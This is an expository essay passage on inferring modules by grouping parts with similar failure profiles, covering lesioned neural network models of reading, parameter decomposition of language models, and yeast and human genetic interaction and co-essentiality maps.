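Nobody designs the division of labour inside a trained neural network, so it is harder to say which grouping of its parts is correct. A long argument about this began with two patients, whose reading Bullinaria describes in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. PW could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones, while CAV could read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. A natural inference is that the brain processes the two kinds of word separately.

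Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, obtained the same contrast from a network with no separate part for concrete or abstract words. The network had learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. Its 32 letter units fed 10 hidden units, which fed 98 units for features of meaning. Another 10 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled a roughly correct pattern towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Further layers turned the meaning into sounds. The only difference that mattered between the two kinds of word was that concrete words activated more features of meaning.

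Removing connections between the letter units and the hidden units mainly harmed performance on abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed performance on concrete words. Concrete words got more help from the clean-up units because they had more features, while abstract words depended more on the direct connections. Both kinds of word used both pathways, which fits the alternative explanation of double dissociation, that two parts serve both tasks to different degrees.

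Bullinaria sees little to disagree about in this result except vocabulary. The lesions correctly showed that the two sites contribute differently to the two kinds of word. Whether the sites are modules depends on the definition, and psychologists have defined "module" in incompatible ways. Bullinaria, who describes himself as a cynic on the matter, suggests avoiding the word. The distinction still matters for grouping components by deletion, because the same failure profile fits both the true claim that the clean-up pathway in Plaut's network matters more for concrete words and the false claim that it is the concrete-word module.

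Another objection is that such models may be too small. In a small network, one hidden unit may contribute so much to an output that it alone acts as a module, and random damage can then produce dissociations in any direction. Bullinaria measured each connection's contribution as a fraction of an output unit's total input. With 30 hidden units, many single contributions were much larger than the total, because others of the opposite sign offset them. With 100 hidden units, very few were. He and Chater had found that double dissociations turned into single ones as networks grew, with regular words always surviving more damage than irregular ones. He advises using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needs. His examples of the problem are two models from 1978 and 1988, but Plaut's model, with layers of 10 units, may have the same problem.

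Some counterexamples remain in larger networks. Bullinaria himself reports a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones in a fully distributed network. Words are better protected against damage if the network was trained on them more often or if they follow a regular pattern. These two kinds of protection can weaken at different rates as damage increases, and the rates also depend on whether the researcher removes units or connections. The two groups of words differ in both frequency and regularity, so the result is partly a warning about the choice of tests.

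In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) simplified Plaut's design by removing the hidden and clean-up units. This left 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to one another. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some networks showed the reverse. Damage to the connections among the meaning units harmed concrete words more, with only a few borderline exceptions at low levels of damage.

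Malharin and colleagues count the mixed result as a double dissociation from a single set of connections, and report that Plaut also found both deficits after damage to one pathway. But they count any network that does worse on one kind of word than on the other, however small the difference. With 100 random lesions, some networks will probably do worse on each kind by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, make this point about their own single-mechanism network, whose apparent dissociations were just the tails of a bell curve. This is a serious problem for neuropsychologists, who may have only two patients and may have noticed them because they were unusual. Researchers can lesion an artificial network a hundred times in each place and average the results, and the averages in Malharin and colleagues' network do distinguish the roles of its two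 sets of connections.

Davies treats a double dissociation as evidence of separate modules, not as proof, so in his view these simulations do not refute it. They add rival explanations, and a theory of separate modules must now explain the deficits better than those do. He also points out that Teuber's original definition required lesions in different places, a condition that cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped. Restoring it would exclude the cases in which two random lesions to one pathway have opposite effects, but not Plaut's contrast between two pathways. Chater, a critic of the method, holds a position close to Davies's. He rejects double dissociation as a general principle for uncovering cognitive structure, but accepts that particular deficits can count against particular models.

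### Double deletions in a simulated cell

Simulated metabolism gives a more favourable result. *Modular epistasis in yeast metabolism* (Daniel Segrè and colleagues, 2005) reports the computed growth of a model yeast cell after every single and double deletion of 890 metabolic genes. The model was a list of chemical reactions and the genes they require. The simulation predicts growth by finding the reaction rates that produce new cell material fastest while the cell makes each intermediate substance exactly as fast as it uses it. Deleting a gene sets the rates of the reactions that depend on it to zero, and the simulation then finds the fastest growth that the remaining reactions allow.

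Segrè and colleagues sorted pairs of genes by the sign of their interaction score. Suppose a cell can make a nutrient by two alternative routes, and losing either one slows its growth. Two genes on the same route interact positively, because the first deletion has already closed the route. Two genes on different routes interact negatively, because deleting both leaves no way to make the nutrient.

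Every link between the two routes is therefore negative. Segrè and colleagues used this regularity to cluster the genes hierarchically, looking for groups in which all the interactions between one group and another had the same sign. A gene's place thus depended on how its group interacted with the others, as well as on its similarity to its neighbours. Genes in the same group tended to share known functions, so much of the model's organisation could be recovered from growth measurements alone.

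This success came under ideal conditions. The simulated deletions are clean, and the growth rates have no measurement error. The simulation also assumes that the cell makes the best possible use of its remaining reactions after every deletion, which a real cell may not do. The list of reactions and the assignment of genes to pathways come from the same biochemical research, so the agreement tests the grouping method more than it reveals anything new about yeast. Measurements of gene interactions in living yeast are a separate test.

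### A modular task does not guarantee a modular network

Patil and colleagues, whose clustering of neurons by their wiring came up earlier, found that an artificial network trained on a task with known parts may not contain those parts, which complicates using such networks to test deletion. One of their tasks had four inputs and four outputs. The first two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs, so a network made of two unconnected halves could have done the task.

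They trained nine networks until each computed the function perfectly. They measured how strongly an input was linked to an output by multiplying the sizes of the weights along each path between them and adding the products. In networks with one hidden layer, the unnecessary links between the halves were clearly weaker than the necessary ones. In networks with two or three hidden layers, they found no reliable difference. Since the outputs were correct, the influences along the unnecessary paths must have cancelled out or failed to reach the outputs. Deleting one neuron could disrupt this cancellation and harm all four outputs. If a deletion study failed to find two clusters in such a network, that result might be accurate.

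Patil and colleagues then made the networks sparser by repeatedly removing the smallest weights and retraining, for as long as the network could still match its original accuracy. This made the two halves visible. In a harder task, many outputs reused an intermediate calculation that three units in the first layer and two in the second could perform. Ordinary training spread this calculation over nearly all the available units, however many there were. Removing weights reduced the second layer to two units in most trials but did not reduce the first to three.

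That required removing whole units first, starting with those estimated to change the network's error least if set to zero. Patil and colleagues report that their full procedure, Neural Sculpting, recovers the structure of a wide range of logical functions and of two tasks with handwritten digits. But repeated removal and retraining produces a different network, so the procedure recovers the structure of the task, which the original network may have solved in a much messier way.

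### Splitting the weights into pieces

If neurons are the wrong units, an alternative is to look for better ones before grouping anything. Parameter decomposition does this by splitting a network's weights into pieces, chosen so that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, developed by researchers mostly at the AI company Goodfire.

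The weights between two layers form a matrix W, and the method approximates it as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the dot product of a pattern v with the incoming activations x, and adds that multiple of a pattern u to the result. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) is the sum of two pieces. The first has v = (1, 0) and u = (2, 1), and the second has v = (0, 1) and u = (0, 3). On the input (0, 1), the first piece contributes nothing, so a researcher can ablate it without any effect. The same is true of the second piece on the input (5, 0).

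A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, so the method trains the pieces to meet several conditions. Together with a small remainder, they must add up to the original weights. A separate network learns to predict each piece's *causal importance* on each input, from 0 (ablating it is harmless) to 1 (it is essential). Training keeps these values as low as possible while requiring the original network's output to stay the same when pieces of low importance are partly or fully ablated, in any combination.

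The requirement covers combinations of pieces because ablating one piece at a time would wrongly make both members of a duplicate pair look unnecessary. An earlier version of the method, stochastic parameter decomposition, checked random combinations. The version by Bushnaq and colleagues searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

A single piece belongs to one weight matrix, but a mechanism may span several, so the last step is to group the pieces. The obvious way is to group pieces that the network needs on the same inputs. This is clustering by failure profile, using a table with a row for each piece, a column for each input, and causal importances as entries. Most such tables contain separately measured losses, but a trained network predicts the entries in this one, so any errors in its predictions carry over to the groups. Bushnaq and colleagues offer a clustering method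 but rarely used it, because they could usually interpret the pieces without it.

### Which similarity finds the planted mechanisms?

In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner kept the decompositions fixed and changed only the measure of similarity between pieces. The report shows no sign of peer review, and Goodfire, which hosts it, has an obvious interest in the method. But the result went against Mayner's prediction. Before running the comparison, he had registered Fisher cosine as his main method and expected it to do better than shared need. Fisher cosine compares two pieces by how small changes to each would shift the network's output, much like the "downstream" scores Lange and colleagues used for neurons.

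The main test used 20 published decompositions of small networks whose mechanisms could be read from their parameters. A second test used 27 decompositions with a known grouping that Mayner had built in. The table gives the average agreement with the true groups, as an adjusted Rand index. K-FAC is another measure based on changes in the output, but it also uses the weights.

| Similarity between pieces | 20 published decompositions | 27 planted decompositions |
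|---|---|---|
| Shared need | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.01 | 0.36 |

On the published networks, shared need scored almost perfectly and Fisher cosine scored at chance. Mayner gave the algorithm the correct number of clusters, which a researcher would not normally know, but shared need also beat Fisher cosine in 99.6 per cent of comparisons across a range of other numbers. Shared need was more sensitive to how he used the importances than to the number of clusters. Converting the importances to yes or no with a cut-off of 0.1 barely changed the score, but a cut-off of 0.01 lowered it to 0.76, presumably because pieces with trivial importance then counted as needed.

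These networks may also suit shared need particularly well. Their true mechanisms correspond to individual input features, so the pieces of one mechanism should be needed together whenever its feature appears. Two mechanisms that were always needed together would have identical rows, and shared need could not separate them. Mayner constructed examples that show a different weakness in Fisher cosine. When two mechanisms responded to unrelated inputs but pushed the output in the same direction, Fisher cosine scored 0.48 lower than shared need.

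K-FAC's low score on the published networks shows that a good similarity measure can still produce poor groups. Given one pair of pieces from the same mechanism and one pair from different mechanisms, K-FAC rated the first pair as more similar about 94 per cent of the time. But false pairs, those from different mechanisms, vastly outnumber true ones. A network with 100 mechanisms of two pieces each would have 100 true pairs and 19,800 false ones. At that success rate, about 1,200 false pairs would on average look more similar than a given true pair, which is more than enough to mislead a clustering algorithm.

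The reversal on the planted decompositions is harder to interpret. Shared need scored 0.47 there at telling true pairs from false ones, where guessing gives 0.50. Mayner had decided before the main test that a score below 0.60 would mean the baseline was not working, so he doesn't count this result as evidence that Fisher cosine is better. That is reasonable, since poor importance values would ruin any grouping based on them. But someone using the method on an unfamiliar network could not make the same check, because calculating the score requires knowing the true groups.

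Mayner also tried the measures on the 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. Nobody knows its true mechanisms, so he tested whether the clusters were useful. His original plan required test passages from documents not used to form the clusters. The dataset doesn't record which document each passage comes from, so he reached no verdict under that plan and wrote a new one before computing any test results. Under the new plan, he kept only some of the clusters active and measured how far the model's next-word predictions moved from the intact model's, over a range of sizes. With 1,024 clusters, the predictions moved least when the clusters came from shared need. K-FAC, Fisher cosine and a third measure based on output changes all did worse, as did a control that ignored the direction of the changes.

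He then ablated the clusters selected for particular behaviours, such as closing a bracket. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", ablating the shared-need clusters lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, compared with 1.8 for the K-FAC clusters. When every other cluster was switched off, the shared-need clusters restored 99.9 per cent of the lost log-probability, and the K-FAC clusters restored almost none. However, ablating the shared-need clusters disrupted unrelated text more. Larger clusters would tend to produce all of these results, whether or not they matched real mechanisms. The compression test is better evidence for shared need because it compares the measures over the same range of sizes.

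## Gene knockouts sorted by their effects

Nobody designed the living cell, so researchers have only partial lists of its modules. Biochemists can pull a protein out of a cell together with whatever is bound to it, and they have catalogued many protein complexes this way without deleting any genes. Databases also record which genes belong to known pathways. Geneticists check their clusters against these lists, then look at the genes whose presence in a cluster the lists don't explain.

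The rows of a geneticist's table are usually knockouts. The columns can be second knockouts, cell lines from different tumours, or thousands of separate measurements on each mutant. When the columns are second knockouts or cell lines, the measurement is usually growth. *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* attributes this preference to how easy growth is to measure on a large scale.

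### Double mutants in yeast

Yeast suits double knockouts because its cells mate. *TheCellMap.org* describes a procedure in which researchers cross one mutant strain, the query, with an array of other mutants. The offspring have two copies of every gene, including one broken copy of each of the two mutated genes. These cells then go through meiosis, which leaves their descendants with one copy of each gene, and the researchers select the descendants that inherited both broken copies. The interaction score compares the size of the resulting colony with the size expected from the two single mutants.

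Costanzo and colleagues covered about 90 per cent of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes with this procedure. They found about 550,000 negative interactions and about 350,000 positive ones. The average gene interacted negatively with about 2 per cent of the genes tested and positively with about 1 per cent. Most entries in a row are therefore close to zero, and the similarity of two rows depends on a small share of the columns.

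Much of the information for grouping genes comes from the essential ones, which a study limited to complete deletions would leave out. Costanzo and colleagues tested 868 essential genes in heat-sensitive versions, at a temperature that left the cells sick but alive. These genes had about five times as many interactions as the others. Among pairs of essential genes, 3.12 per cent had rows of interaction scores that correlated at 0.2 or more, compared with 0.12 per cent of pairs of nonessential genes.

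To see how the groups relate to one another, they took the 936 genes that had at least one close match and built a tree from the rows alone. They then compared its branches with lists of known complexes, processes and locations in the cell:

| Correlation between rows | What the clusters match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.4 | Protein complexes and pathways | The complex that marks where DNA copying starts |
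| 0.2 to 0.4 | Biological processes | DNA replication and repair |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | Cell compartments | The nucleus |

Five small clusters joined into one larger cluster of genes for making and repairing DNA. Near the top of the tree, clusters for DNA repair, chromosome segregation and transcription merged. These processes share little except that they all take place in the nucleus, and the table has no column for where a protein works.

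Because the clusters are nested, cutting the tree at different heights gives different groupings, and more than one can be right. This partly settles how many clusters to look for. The top level needs more caution, because two rows that correlate at 0.1 share only 1 per cent of their variation. The match with cell compartments is a tendency across many genes, so it is little help in placing a single gene.

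The tree also covers only about a sixth of the 5,416 genes in the map. A separate search for regions of the network with a common function found 17, containing 1,343 genes in total. About 1,000 genes had few interactions and mostly uninformative rows. Some of these may matter only under conditions that nobody tested, and some duplicate genes have a backup that hides the effect of losing them.

Genes with many roles tended to lie outside the dense regions. The genes for Hsp90, a protein that many signalling pathways depend on, are an example. Like component E in the worked table, they fit no single cluster. A network that links only similar rows can leave such genes unplaced, whereas an algorithm that must assign every gene would have put them in a cluster.

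### What the sign of an interaction depends on

In Segrè's simulated yeast cell, two genes on the same route interacted positively. This pattern holds only partly in living yeast. Costanzo and colleagues examined 97 protein complexes encoded mostly by nonessential genes and found an excess of positive interactions between members in 20 and an excess of negative ones in 5. Among 44 complexes encoded mostly by essential genes, 35 had an excess of negative interactions and none had an excess of positive ones.

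The difference probably comes from how the genes were disabled. Removing one member of a nonessential complex can disable it completely, so removing a second member does no further harm. But the researchers had only weakened the essential genes, so a second mutation could further damage a complex that still partly worked. Two members of one complex can therefore have a positive or a negative interaction, depending on how completely the genes were disabled. Grouping genes by the similarity of their whole rows avoids some of this trouble, since members of an essential complex tend to share their interactions with other genes, whether they interact positively or negatively with each other.

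Positive interactions between essential genes had no detectable link with shared function. In 78 per cent of cases, the two genes' products seemed to work in different compartments. Many of these interactions involve the proteasome, the machinery that destroys damaged proteins. A heat-sensitive mutant protein is often unstable, so weakening the proteasome leaves more of it to do its job. Costanzo and colleagues estimate that about 30 per cent of the proteasome's positive interactions arise this way. In other cases, one mutation slows the cell's cycle of growth and division, which hides the harm from a second mutation.

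These positive scores were about as reproducible as the negative ones, so they are not measurement noise. Repeating the experiment would produce the same link between the proteasome and an unrelated gene, because the link comes from how the researchers weakened that gene.

### Predictions taken to the laboratory

Agreement with known complexes can't show whether a map is right about genes that nobody has studied. One such gene was *YJR141W*, which yeast needs to live. Its row resembled those of genes in two complexes that finish new messenger RNA by cutting it at its end and adding a tail. Messenger RNA is the copy of a gene from which the cell makes a protein.

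Costanzo and colleagues tested the prediction in three ways that did not involve colony size. The gene's protein binds to two members of one of the complexes. Material from a mutant with a weakened version of the gene cut RNA poorly in a test tube. Sequencing the mutant's RNA showed faulty processing across the genome, with cuts tending to fall too far downstream. They named the gene *IPA1*, for "important for cleavage and polyadenylation". The physical binding makes a direct role in RNA processing much more likely, although weakening an essential gene could also disrupt processing indirectly.

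Costanzo and colleagues also found six poorly understood genes that had very similar rows but belonged to no known complex. These genes had strong negative interactions with genes that make aromatic amino acids, a group of protein building blocks. The row of one of those amino-acid genes included both the six genes and two transporters that bring such amino acids into the cell, so the researchers looked at the transporters. In mutants lacking members of this group of six, the transporter Bap2 ended up in the wrong place, and the cells took up less of the amino acid phenylalanine.

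This is good evidence that the six genes affect a common process, but it is weaker evidence for a module than the work on *IPA1*, because several genes can disturb the same transporter without working together. The researchers also chose which cases to pursue, so these two examples show that a cluster can lead to a correct prediction but not how often one does.

### The human map

Human cells don't mate in a dish, and they have more than three times as many protein-coding genes as yeast. Geneticists usually knock out their genes with CRISPR, which uses an enzyme that cuts DNA where a short guide RNA directs it. The cell often repairs the cut badly, which disables the gene. *A network of human functional gene interactions from knockout fitness screens* (Kim, Dede and colleagues, 2019) reports that the largest CRISPR library of double knockouts then available contained 490,000 pairs of guides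 but covered only the pairs among 207 genes, or about 0.01 per cent of all human gene pairs.

Smaller maps can still show which functional group a gene belongs to. *Mapping the genetic landscape of human cells* reports interactions for 222,784 gene pairs in two cancer cell lines. In its groupings, an obscure gene, *TMEM261*, turned out to be part of the electron transport chain, which mitochondria use to release energy. *Comprehensive interrogation of synthetic lethality in the DNA damage response* covers every pair among 548 DNA-repair genes. For that map, the researchers reduced the genes' activity without cutting the DNA, because cuts would have activated the repair system and mixed the effects of the method with those of losing the genes.

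Billmann, Costanzo and colleagues (2026) come closest to the yeast map in *Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles*. They used HAP1, a human cell line with one copy of each chromosome instead of two, and made lines each missing one of 222 query genes. *Mapping of DDX11 genetic interactions defines sister chromatid cohesion* explains how such a screen works. Researchers infect a query line with a library of about 71,000 guides that target some 18,000 genes. They count the guides at the start and after the cells have doubled 16 times. Guides against genes that the cells need become rarer. If a guide declines more in the query line than in 21 screens of normal HAP1 cells, its target and the query gene have a negative interaction.

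In this way Billmann and colleagues tested about 4 million gene pairs, under 3 per cent of all possible pairs, and found about 89,000 interactions. The final table has a row for each of 17,297 genes, but only 222 different query genes to distinguish one row from another, compared with thousands in yeast. The choice of queries therefore matters much more than in the yeast map.

The researchers checked their results in two ways. The first used the library's guides against each line's own query gene. If that gene is already gone, these guides should do no further harm, which will appear as a positive interaction whenever losing the gene slows growth. The scores followed this pattern, which indicates that the great majority of the query lines had completely lost the intended gene. For the second check, the researchers rescreened five queries with about 30 new guides for each of some 1,200 genes.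 The new guides reproduced both positive and negative interactions, so these did not come from quirks of the original guides.

About 1,600 human genes with high-confidence rows, excluding those with mitochondrial roles, formed the same three levels of groups as the yeast genes, from complexes to processes to compartments. The researchers also tested the map by treating cells with NGI-1, a drug that blocks the complex that attaches sugar chains to proteins. Knockouts that changed the cells' sensitivity to the drug clustered in the part of the map for attaching sugars and moving proteins around the cell. The map therefore helped to explain a result from a drug with a known target, and might do the same for a drug whose target is unknown.

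Comparing species provides a check that shuffling a single dataset cannot. Gene pairs that interacted negatively in HAP1 cells also tended to do so in yeast, but positive interactions showed no such tendency. This fits the finding in yeast that many positive interactions reflect the state of the cell or the method used to weaken a gene. Human gene pairs with very similar rows were also more likely than other pairs to have yeast counterparts with similar rows.

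Billmann and colleagues compared the row of a human gene, *PTAR1*, with the rows of 4,847 yeast genes and followed up a possible counterpart called *ECM9*. Yeast dies without *ECM9*, but the cells survived when the researchers gave them *PTAR1* together with a second human gene, *RABGGTB*. This experiment showed that the human genes could do the missing gene's job, whereas similar failure profiles show only that two losses have similar consequences.

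### Cell lines in place of second deletions

Tumour cells differ from one another in many genes, so Kim and colleagues reasoned that a panel of cancer cell lines could replace a set of query strains. A researcher knocks out one gene at a time in every line and records how much each knockout slows growth. Each gene's measurements form a row, with one entry per cell line, that shows how the need for the gene varies with the cell's other mutations. The correlation between two genes' rows is their co-essentiality.

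Skin cancers with a mutation in the gene *BRAF* show why grouping genes by their knockout effects works. The mutation drives the cells' growth through a chain of signals, so cell lines from these cancers need *BRAF*, and the genes *MAP2K1* and *MAPK1* further along the chain, more than other lines do. The effects of knocking out the three genes therefore vary together across cell lines, and Kim and colleagues found the genes in one cluster.

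The method depends on this variation. A gene that all cells need equally has a flat row, like component E, and its correlations are mostly noise. Kim and colleagues found that co-essentiality poorly predicted which complexes such genes belong to. The rows of genes that cells can do without also poorly predicted shared function, so the researchers kept only genes that at least three cell lines needed. A set of 17 leukaemia lines gave weaker results than their main set, despite high-quality screens, because the lines were too similar.

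After discarding poor screens, the researchers had 276 cell lines and 5,387 genes. They linked significantly correlated pairs of genes, which produced a network of more than 3,300 genes and 68,813 links, and ran a clustering algorithm on it. At a strict threshold, 53 clusters containing 1,422 genes matched known protein complexes. Another 44 clusters, containing 413 genes, matched known processes, pathways or locations. They labelled 30 other clusters as artefacts of extra copies of DNA.

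The *BRAF* cluster also contains *SOX10* and two other genes that help to control the identity of the tissue from which skin cancers develop. Kim and colleagues take this as a clue to what cells of that type require. But the cluster combines a signalling chain with a set of cell-identity genes, grouped together because the same tumours need both. Only a few clusters were specific to one tissue, so most of the network did not arise this way. The *BRAF* cluster is still a reason to check which cell lines produced a correlation before calling a cluster a module.

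Genes with related jobs can also have opposite rows. *MYC* and *MYCN* are near-duplicates, and which one drives growth depends on the tumour. Their rows correlate at −0.49. *TP53* restrains growth, and *MDM2* suppresses *TP53*. Their rows correlate at −0.86, because cells with a working copy of *TP53* grow faster without it and slower without *MDM2*. A strong negative correlation is evidence that two genes are connected, but they may either replace or oppose each other. An algorithm that groups only similar rows will separate them either way.

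### Related lines count as fewer tests

Suppose 20 cell lines are unrelated, and each of two genes matters in exactly 10 of them. The chance that they matter in the same 10 is 1 in 184,756. Now suppose 10 lines come from skin and 10 from lung, and each gene matters in all the lines from one tissue and none from the other. The chance of a perfect match is then 1 in 2. A perfect match gives a correlation of 1.0 in both cases, but in the second case the 20 lines effectively amount to a single test.

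Whitening reduces the influence of groups of related cell lines. According to Gheorghe and Hart, Wainberg and colleagues (2021) introduced one version of this correction in *A genome-wide atlas of co-essential modules assigns function to uncharacterized genes*. Wainberg and colleagues argued that ordinary correlations make too many links look significant when some kinds of cell have more weight than others, and that regression on whitened data works better. Gheorghe and Hart's comparison indicates that the benefit came from the whitening, not the regression.

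Whitening also makes the correlations smaller, so the pair at a given rank often has a considerably weaker correlation than the pair at that rank before whitening, even though it is more likely to belong to a known pathway. A cut-off such as 0.2 can therefore mean different things in different networks. Whitening may also make some real biology harder to detect, such as the dependence of skin cancers on *BRAF*, because it gives less weight to the variation that related cell lines share.

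### How much of the genome the networks cover

A single CRISPR screen rarely finds more than 2,000 genes whose loss harms growth. Gheorghe and Hart report that properly built co-essentiality networks contain more than 10,000 genes, over half of all protein-coding genes. The networks can include more genes because small effects that would be missed in one cell line can add up to a recognisable pattern across hundreds.

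The accuracy at this coverage is high by the usual measure. Gheorghe and Hart counted how many linked pairs share a pathway and how many come from different pathways, then divided the ratio of the two counts by the same ratio for all annotated genes. They set their threshold at about 27, the value for hu.MAP 2.0, a large collection of physically identified complexes.

But a gene counts as covered if it has at least one link. The best of these networks had about 17,000 links at that threshold, or an average of 3.4 per gene across 10,000 genes. That is often enough to suggest what a gene does, but not to outline a module.

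Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Co-essentiality Network of Cancer Driver Genes Better Prioritizes Anticancer Drugs*, used 769 cell lines to build a network of 18,119 genes. It has about 8.1 million links, nearly 900 per gene, so it covers more genes but uses a much looser standard for what counts as a link. Stronger links were more likely to join genes from the same known pathway or complex. In 17 of 19 cancer types, genes whose mutations drive the cancer were more densely connected in this network than in networks based on protein binding, gene activity or chemical marks on DNA. With a different list of driver genes, the number fell to 12. This test favours co-essentiality, since both the network and the lists of driver genes concern what makes cancer cells grow.

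Some functions are missing no matter how many links are included. Gheorghe and Hart point out that these screens systematically miss genes for secretion and for communication between cells. The likely reason is that all the mutants grow together in one dish. A cell that can no longer release a signal can use the signals its neighbours release, so it grows normally and its row stays empty. Whitening and better clustering algorithms cannot recover these functions, because growing the mutants together prevents the defects that would reveal them.

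Clustering the whole genome at once adds its own bias. Amici, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *FIREWORKS*, observe that it mostly finds genes that always work together, such as members of one complex, and technical artefacts, such as groups of neighbouring genes. Regulators with several changing partners seldom form a cluster of their own. *FIREWORKS* instead starts from one gene, takes the 30 genes with the strongest positive correlations and the 30 with the strongest negative ones, and adds further genes that connect them.

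The genes whose knockout effects correlated with those of *NDUFAF8*, a component of a mitochondrial complex, formed one tightly connected group. The genes correlated with *RHEB*, which helps to control cell growth, formed several groups, including a positively correlated one for the growth-promoting complex that *RHEB* activates and a negatively correlated one for the complex that inhibits *RHEB*. A gene's position in a network can therefore be informative even if the gene doesn't belong to a single cluster.

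Amici and colleagues compared these networks with 10,000 simulated genes whose growth effects they drew at random. Every real gene had stronger correlations than at least 99.5 per cent of the simulated ones. But drawing effects at random also removes the resemblance between related cell lines, so a real gene could pass this test because it matters mainly in one tissue. The result therefore shows that the correlations are not due to chance, but it does not show that they come from a shared function.

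Double knockouts are a more demanding test. *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells* uses co-essentiality clusters to choose which genes to knock out together, on the hypothesis that large, coherent clusters are rich in genetic interactions. If a cluster exists only because certain tumours happen to need the same genes, knocking out pairs of its members in a single cell line should not reveal an excess of interactions.

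### Mitochondria and the appearance of success

Researchers usually measure agreement with known pathways by counting pairs of genes, which gives large complexes too much influence. A complex of 80 proteins has 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 pairs, while ten complexes of 8 proteins have 280 pairs in total. A network that recovered only the large complex would find 92 per cent of the true pairs but miss ten of the eleven complexes.

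Mitochondria contain several large complexes, and cell lines presumably differ in how much they rely on mitochondria for energy, so mitochondrial genes have strong and variable rows. Rahman and colleagues (2021) reported this bias in *A method for benchmarking genetic screens reveals a predominant mitochondrial bias*. Gheorghe and Hart found the same bias in Reactome, the pathway database they used for scoring. A very large number of its gene pairs came from six pathways, which cover respiration and protein synthesis inside mitochondria. Billmann and colleagues scored the cancer-cell network with and without mitochondrial genes. These genes dominated the network's precision, and its performance dropped without them.

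The mitochondrial clusters are real modules, because the parts of the mitochondrial ribosome form a physical complex and work together. But finding them is not evidence that a small cluster of unfamiliar genes elsewhere in the same network is also a module.

Gheorghe and Hart dealt with the problem by removing the six pathways from the reference list, which makes the score fairer but doesn't change the network. Other corrections change the data. Whitening should help because it scales all sources of variation to the same size, and a pattern shared by hundreds of genes is one of the largest. Billmann and colleagues repeated many of their analyses without mitochondrial genes. They also excluded 507 genes whose single knockouts had variable effects on growth before building their network.

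The right correction depends on how the data will be used. Someone studying mitochondria would want to keep these genes and might find them among the most reliable parts of the data. Someone trying to identify an unknown gene outside the mitochondria needs to know how accurate the remaining links are, which a score for the whole network can badly misrepresent.

### When the measurement changes

Growth is a single number, and very different faults can slow it by the same amount. Researchers get more information by measuring how a deletion changes the activity of thousands of other genes, based on how much RNA the cell makes from each. One experiment then gives each mutant a row with thousands of columns, and even a gene that all cells need can have a distinctive row.

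Hughes and colleagues (2000) used this approach on yeast mutants in *Functional discovery via a compendium of expression profiles*. Replogle and colleagues (2022) applied it at the scale of the human genome in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*. Perturb-seq reads the RNA in individual cells and identifies which gene the researchers switched off in each. Microscope images of mutant cells can also provide many measurements for each row.

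The thousands of columns of RNA measurements may amount to far fewer independent tests, because the RNA levels of many genes rise and fall together, for instance when a cell is under stress. As with component E, two deletions that both make a cell ill can have similar RNA profiles even if the deleted genes do unrelated jobs.

Billmann and colleagues clustered 60 of their HAP1 query mutants twice, once by changes in gene activity and once by genetic interactions. Two groups of mutants appeared in both results. The researchers used these groups' interaction profiles to correct the whole table before they built their network, which suggests that they saw a broad signal obscuring more specific ones. Another researcher might take such groups as the best candidates for modules, since they don't depend on one type of measurement.

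Genes can therefore stay grouped under a different measurement either because they work together or because losing any of them puts the cell into the same general state. The follow-up work on *IPA1* avoided this ambiguity by measuring the specific process the cluster suggested. The gene's protein binds to the machinery that cuts RNA, which poor growth or a general stress response would not by itself explain.

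## False groups caused by damage to neighbouring parts

Two components can have matching failure profiles because deleting either one also damages something that lies near both. Shuffling the table or repeating the experiment will not reveal that such a match is false. Researchers have found this error in studies of human cells, yeast and stroke patients, where they could recognise it because the false matches followed the layout of chromosomes or blood vessels.

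### Knockouts compared by photograph

Lazar, Celik and colleagues (2024), in *High-resolution genome-wide mapping of chromosome-arm-scale truncations induced by CRISPR–Cas9 editing*, compared knockouts by how they changed the appearance of cells. They targeted 17,065 genes in cells from the lining of human umbilical veins, usually with six guide RNAs per gene and 24 samples per guide. They stained the cells with six dyes, imaged them under a microscope, and used a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers. They then combined the lists for each gene into one and compared genes by the cosine similarity of their combined lists. The researchers work at Recursion, a drug company that builds maps from such comparisons.

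The map recovered much known biology. For example, knockouts of genes for the proteasome resembled one another, as did knockouts within several signalling pathways. But when the researchers listed the genes in the order in which they lie on the chromosomes, they also saw large square blocks of similar knockouts. Each block covered one arm of a chromosome. (A chromosome has two arms that meet at the centromere, and each arm ends in a telomere.)

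To measure this proximity bias, Lazar and colleagues estimated the probability that a pair of genes on the same chromosome arm looks more alike than a pair on different arms. It was 0.71, compared with the 0.5 expected if position made no difference. The probability was 0.72 in images from another project, which had knocked out 7,975 genes in bone-cancer cells. That project had used a different method to deliver Cas9, the enzyme that cuts the DNA, and different software to measure the images. Every chromosome arm they tested showed the bias in both datasets.

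### From similar neighbours to broken chromosomes

Neighbouring genes sometimes do related jobs, so some of the similarity could have been genuine. The bone-cancer cells offered a way to check, because part of the long arm of their chromosome 5 has joined part of the long arm of chromosome 19. Knockouts of genes on the two joined parts resembled each other, and the block of similarity closely matched the known boundaries of the fusion. The vein cells, which lack the fusion, had no such block. The similarity therefore followed the physical connection between the genes, which is hard to explain by what the genes do.

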